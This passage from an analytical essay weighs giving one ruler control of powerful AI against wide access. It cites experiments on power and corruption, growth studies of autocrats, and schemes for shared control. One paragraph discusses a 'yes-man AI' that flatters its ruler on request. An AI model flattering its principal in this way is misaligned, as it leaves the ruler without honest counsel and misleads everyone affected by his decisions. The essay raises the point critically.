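If V is 100, this comes to 90, so a single ruler is better than wide access only if wide access has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation. If V is 1,000, this comes to 45, so the chance would have to be above 55 per cent. Herd gives no figure for that chance.

One reader objected that Herd had shown only that powerful people do evil for profit or pleasure, which is how most evil happens. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to someone who could produce as much as they wanted. That may be true of greed, but it is less convincing for positional goods such as admiration. Unlimited production can't make everyone the most admired person in the world, and Herd lists a ruler's desire for adulation among the risks.

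### Experiments on whether power corrupts

Psychologists have tested what power does to people, but only on a small scale. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment in which David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise a simulated task and told half of them they had various powers over their subordinates. Many later experimenters only asked people to imagine or remember having power, so participants may have behaved as they thought the experimenter expected.

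In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose leaders, who decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. Every 5 units a leader took cost the followers 6, so selfish leaders made the group as a whole poorer. Leaders had more power if they had more followers or more options for dividing the money. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, each of these independently made leaders more corrupt.

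In the second experiment, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions and knew what participants had said a responsible leader should do. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. People who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power might corrupt people by making them feel entitled, particularly if they have high testosterone.

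Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues reused the design with 177 student leaders in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019). Leaders had one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. Those with three options could earn at most €13.50 and had to leave each follower at least €6.50. Those with four could earn up to €18.50 and leave a follower as little as €0.50.

Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, but this does not show that power changed them. Someone who takes €18.50 may have been just as greedy when the most she could take was €13.50. Having three followers made leaders' reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled, which is better evidence that power changes people. However, Giurge and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that this change in reasoning made leaders more selfish.

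Like Herd's ruler, the leaders in these games could not be removed or punished, so fear of losing power cannot explain why they took more. But they were students who still wanted money, and they held power only during the experiment.

Bendahan and colleagues' own model shows why this matters. Suppose a leader takes x for herself when the social norm allows only n. Leaving out what she started with, her satisfaction is

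lx − c(x − n),

where l is what each extra unit is worth to her and c is the discomfort of breaking the norm by one unit. She will break the norm if l is greater than c. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces c. If l is 5, a fall in c from 6 to 4 is enough to corrupt her.

Herd's ruler already has everything, so l should fall as well. If another palace were worth only 0.1 to him, even a c of 0.2 would stop him from taking it from someone else. The experiments kept l fixed, so they cannot show whether l or c would fall faster. l might not fall for a ruler who wants to convert everyone to his religion.

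One earlier result supports Herd. According to Giurge and colleagues, Handgraaf and others found in 2008 that power made people more selfish, but that the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps total dependence makes some people feel responsible. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or...* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), a written debate, Herd's opponent cites King Leopold II as a counterexample, since he was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. Herd blames the rubber trade. Leopold's case can't show which explanation is right, because he had both more power over the Congolese and more to gain from exploiting them.

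### Good and bad autocrats

Admirers of strong rulers often point to results, such as Singapore's prosperity under Lee Kuan Yew. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, and compared growth in the five years before and after each death. Leaders often lose office because of the economy, so comparing growth before and after other departures could be misleading.

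If leaders made no difference, growth would change across these deaths about as much as it does at other times. In fact, the variance of the changes was 31 per cent larger than normal. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, so a leader one standard deviation better than average would raise growth by about

6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year,

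where 5 is the number of years on each side of the death. This assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to that of his predecessor.

For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken found particularly strong effects in autocracies without political parties and none in autocracies with them. In their most famous case, China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

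A difference of 2.1 points becomes very large over a long reign. Suppose growth under an average autocrat is 2 per cent a year. After 20 years, a country whose ruler was one standard deviation better than average would be 2.2 times as rich as at the start, while one whose ruler was one standard deviation worse would be slightly poorer. Concentrated power can therefore do a lot of economic good if the right person has it.

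Jones and Olken also looked for signs that power corrupts. If rulers managed the economy worse the longer they stayed in power, growth should improve more after the death of one who had ruled for decades. Jones and Olken found neither this pattern nor the opposite, which might be expected if rulers improved with experience.

On average, growth hardly changed when a leader died, so this study measures the size of leaders' effects but not whether good or bad effects are more common. Rizio and Skali (2020) addressed that question in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, using data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted the autocrats under whom growth was significantly higher or lower than average. By chance alone, 25 autocrats per 1,000 should fall into each group. They found 33 per 1,000 with higher growth, which is too close to 25 to distinguish from luck,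 and 68 per 1,000 with lower growth.

In the simplest version of this comparison, slow growth counts against a ruler even though the country's geography or history may have caused it. The evidence about the successful autocrats is more convincing. Rizio and Skali found that growth had usually been just as high before these rulers took over. Choosing rulers for high growth during their reigns should make growth appear to rise when they arrived, so it is striking that it usually didn't.

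These findings weaken the case for benevolent autocracy, because the extra risk seems to be mostly of bad outcomes. They also raise a problem for the claim that secure rulers govern better. Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which autocrats promote growth because the elite can still remove them. If that is why some autocrats do well, making them impossible to remove would take away their reason to govern well. Herd can answer that no past ruler was as secure or as well advised as the one he imagines, but in that case history cannot support his optimism either.

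### Selection, flattery and the lack of a remedy

Herd guesses that people who are sadistic towards most others make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, but he accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful. If they were exactly 1 per cent and 11 times as likely as others to win control, the chance of getting one would be

(0.01 × 11) / (0.01 × 11 + 0.99) = 0.10, or 10 per cent,

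the top of his range. If they were 30 times as likely, it would be 23 per cent. A contest to control the first superintelligence might select for ruthlessness at least that strongly, because a scrupulous person might refuse to take part.

Choosing the ruler carefully would only move the problem to whoever did the choosing. Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnapped the world's rulers and injected them with benevolence. He observed that the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting soldiers with ferocity.

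An AI that can give good advice would not necessarily help a ruler who prefers flattery. In the debate, cousin_it argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would now want a "yes-man AI". Herd thinks a superintelligence would probably flatter its owner only on request, and that a ruler would remember having asked. But he concedes that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to ask for flattery. A human adviser may refuse to flatter, or resign, but Herd's argument requires an AI that obeys.

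A reader of the debate also questioned whether comfort improves people. The reader suggested imagining the ruler as a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, faces challenges only when he asks for them, and so might never grow up. An adult ruler could also change, but the reader saw no reason to expect the change to lead, as Herd expects, to a broadly libertarian concern for everyone's welfare. An AI might just as easily lead him to Confucianism or Scientology.

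Voters who misjudge a president can replace him, and Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators now depend on people who might stop obeying. But nobody could correct a mistake about Herd's ruler. This objection alone does not defeat Herd or Bostrom, because the destruction of civilisation would be irreversible too. Still, a world that keeps power dispersed can usually concentrate it later, whereas an unremovable ruler has to agree to give it up. This favours waiting before concentrating power, unless the danger would arrive too quickly for anyone to respond, as Bostrom fears.

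### Controlling only the most dangerous capabilities

There are options between having one ruler and giving everyone the means of mass destruction. Bostrom suggests checking the staff of some biological laboratories and licensing amateurs who experiment with biotechnology. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines. Laboratories would depend on those companies for DNA, but the companies would have no power over national elections.

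A reader of the debate proposed something similar for AI. Companies already offer wide access to powerful models while restricting dangerous uses. The reader would keep this arrangement but have the public choose the restrictions more democratically, and make it much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to seize the system. Herd thinks control by a small group would be safer than control by one person, and safer still under democratic direction. He also suggests that encryption and publicly verifiable AI might let many parties share control of a surveillance system. The AI would answer questions about threats and keep everything else private.

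Shared control can greatly reduce the risk from malevolent individuals. Suppose nine people hold keys to a dangerous system, and any five can use it together. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least five are malevolent is about 0.09 per cent. If a head of government chose all nine for their loyalty, that chance could rise close to the 10 per cent risk from one person in sole control.

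These measures work best when a weapon needs something scarce. Licensing DNA machines is feasible, but no government could license every piece of glass and every battery. Someone also has to enforce the restrictions. cousin_it's argument that wide access to AI would be safe relies on police drones, the US National Security Agency and "the big guy with the big AI" to stop the worst attacks. Herd replies in his essay that anyone strong enough to stop those attacks could probably use the same power against everyone else.
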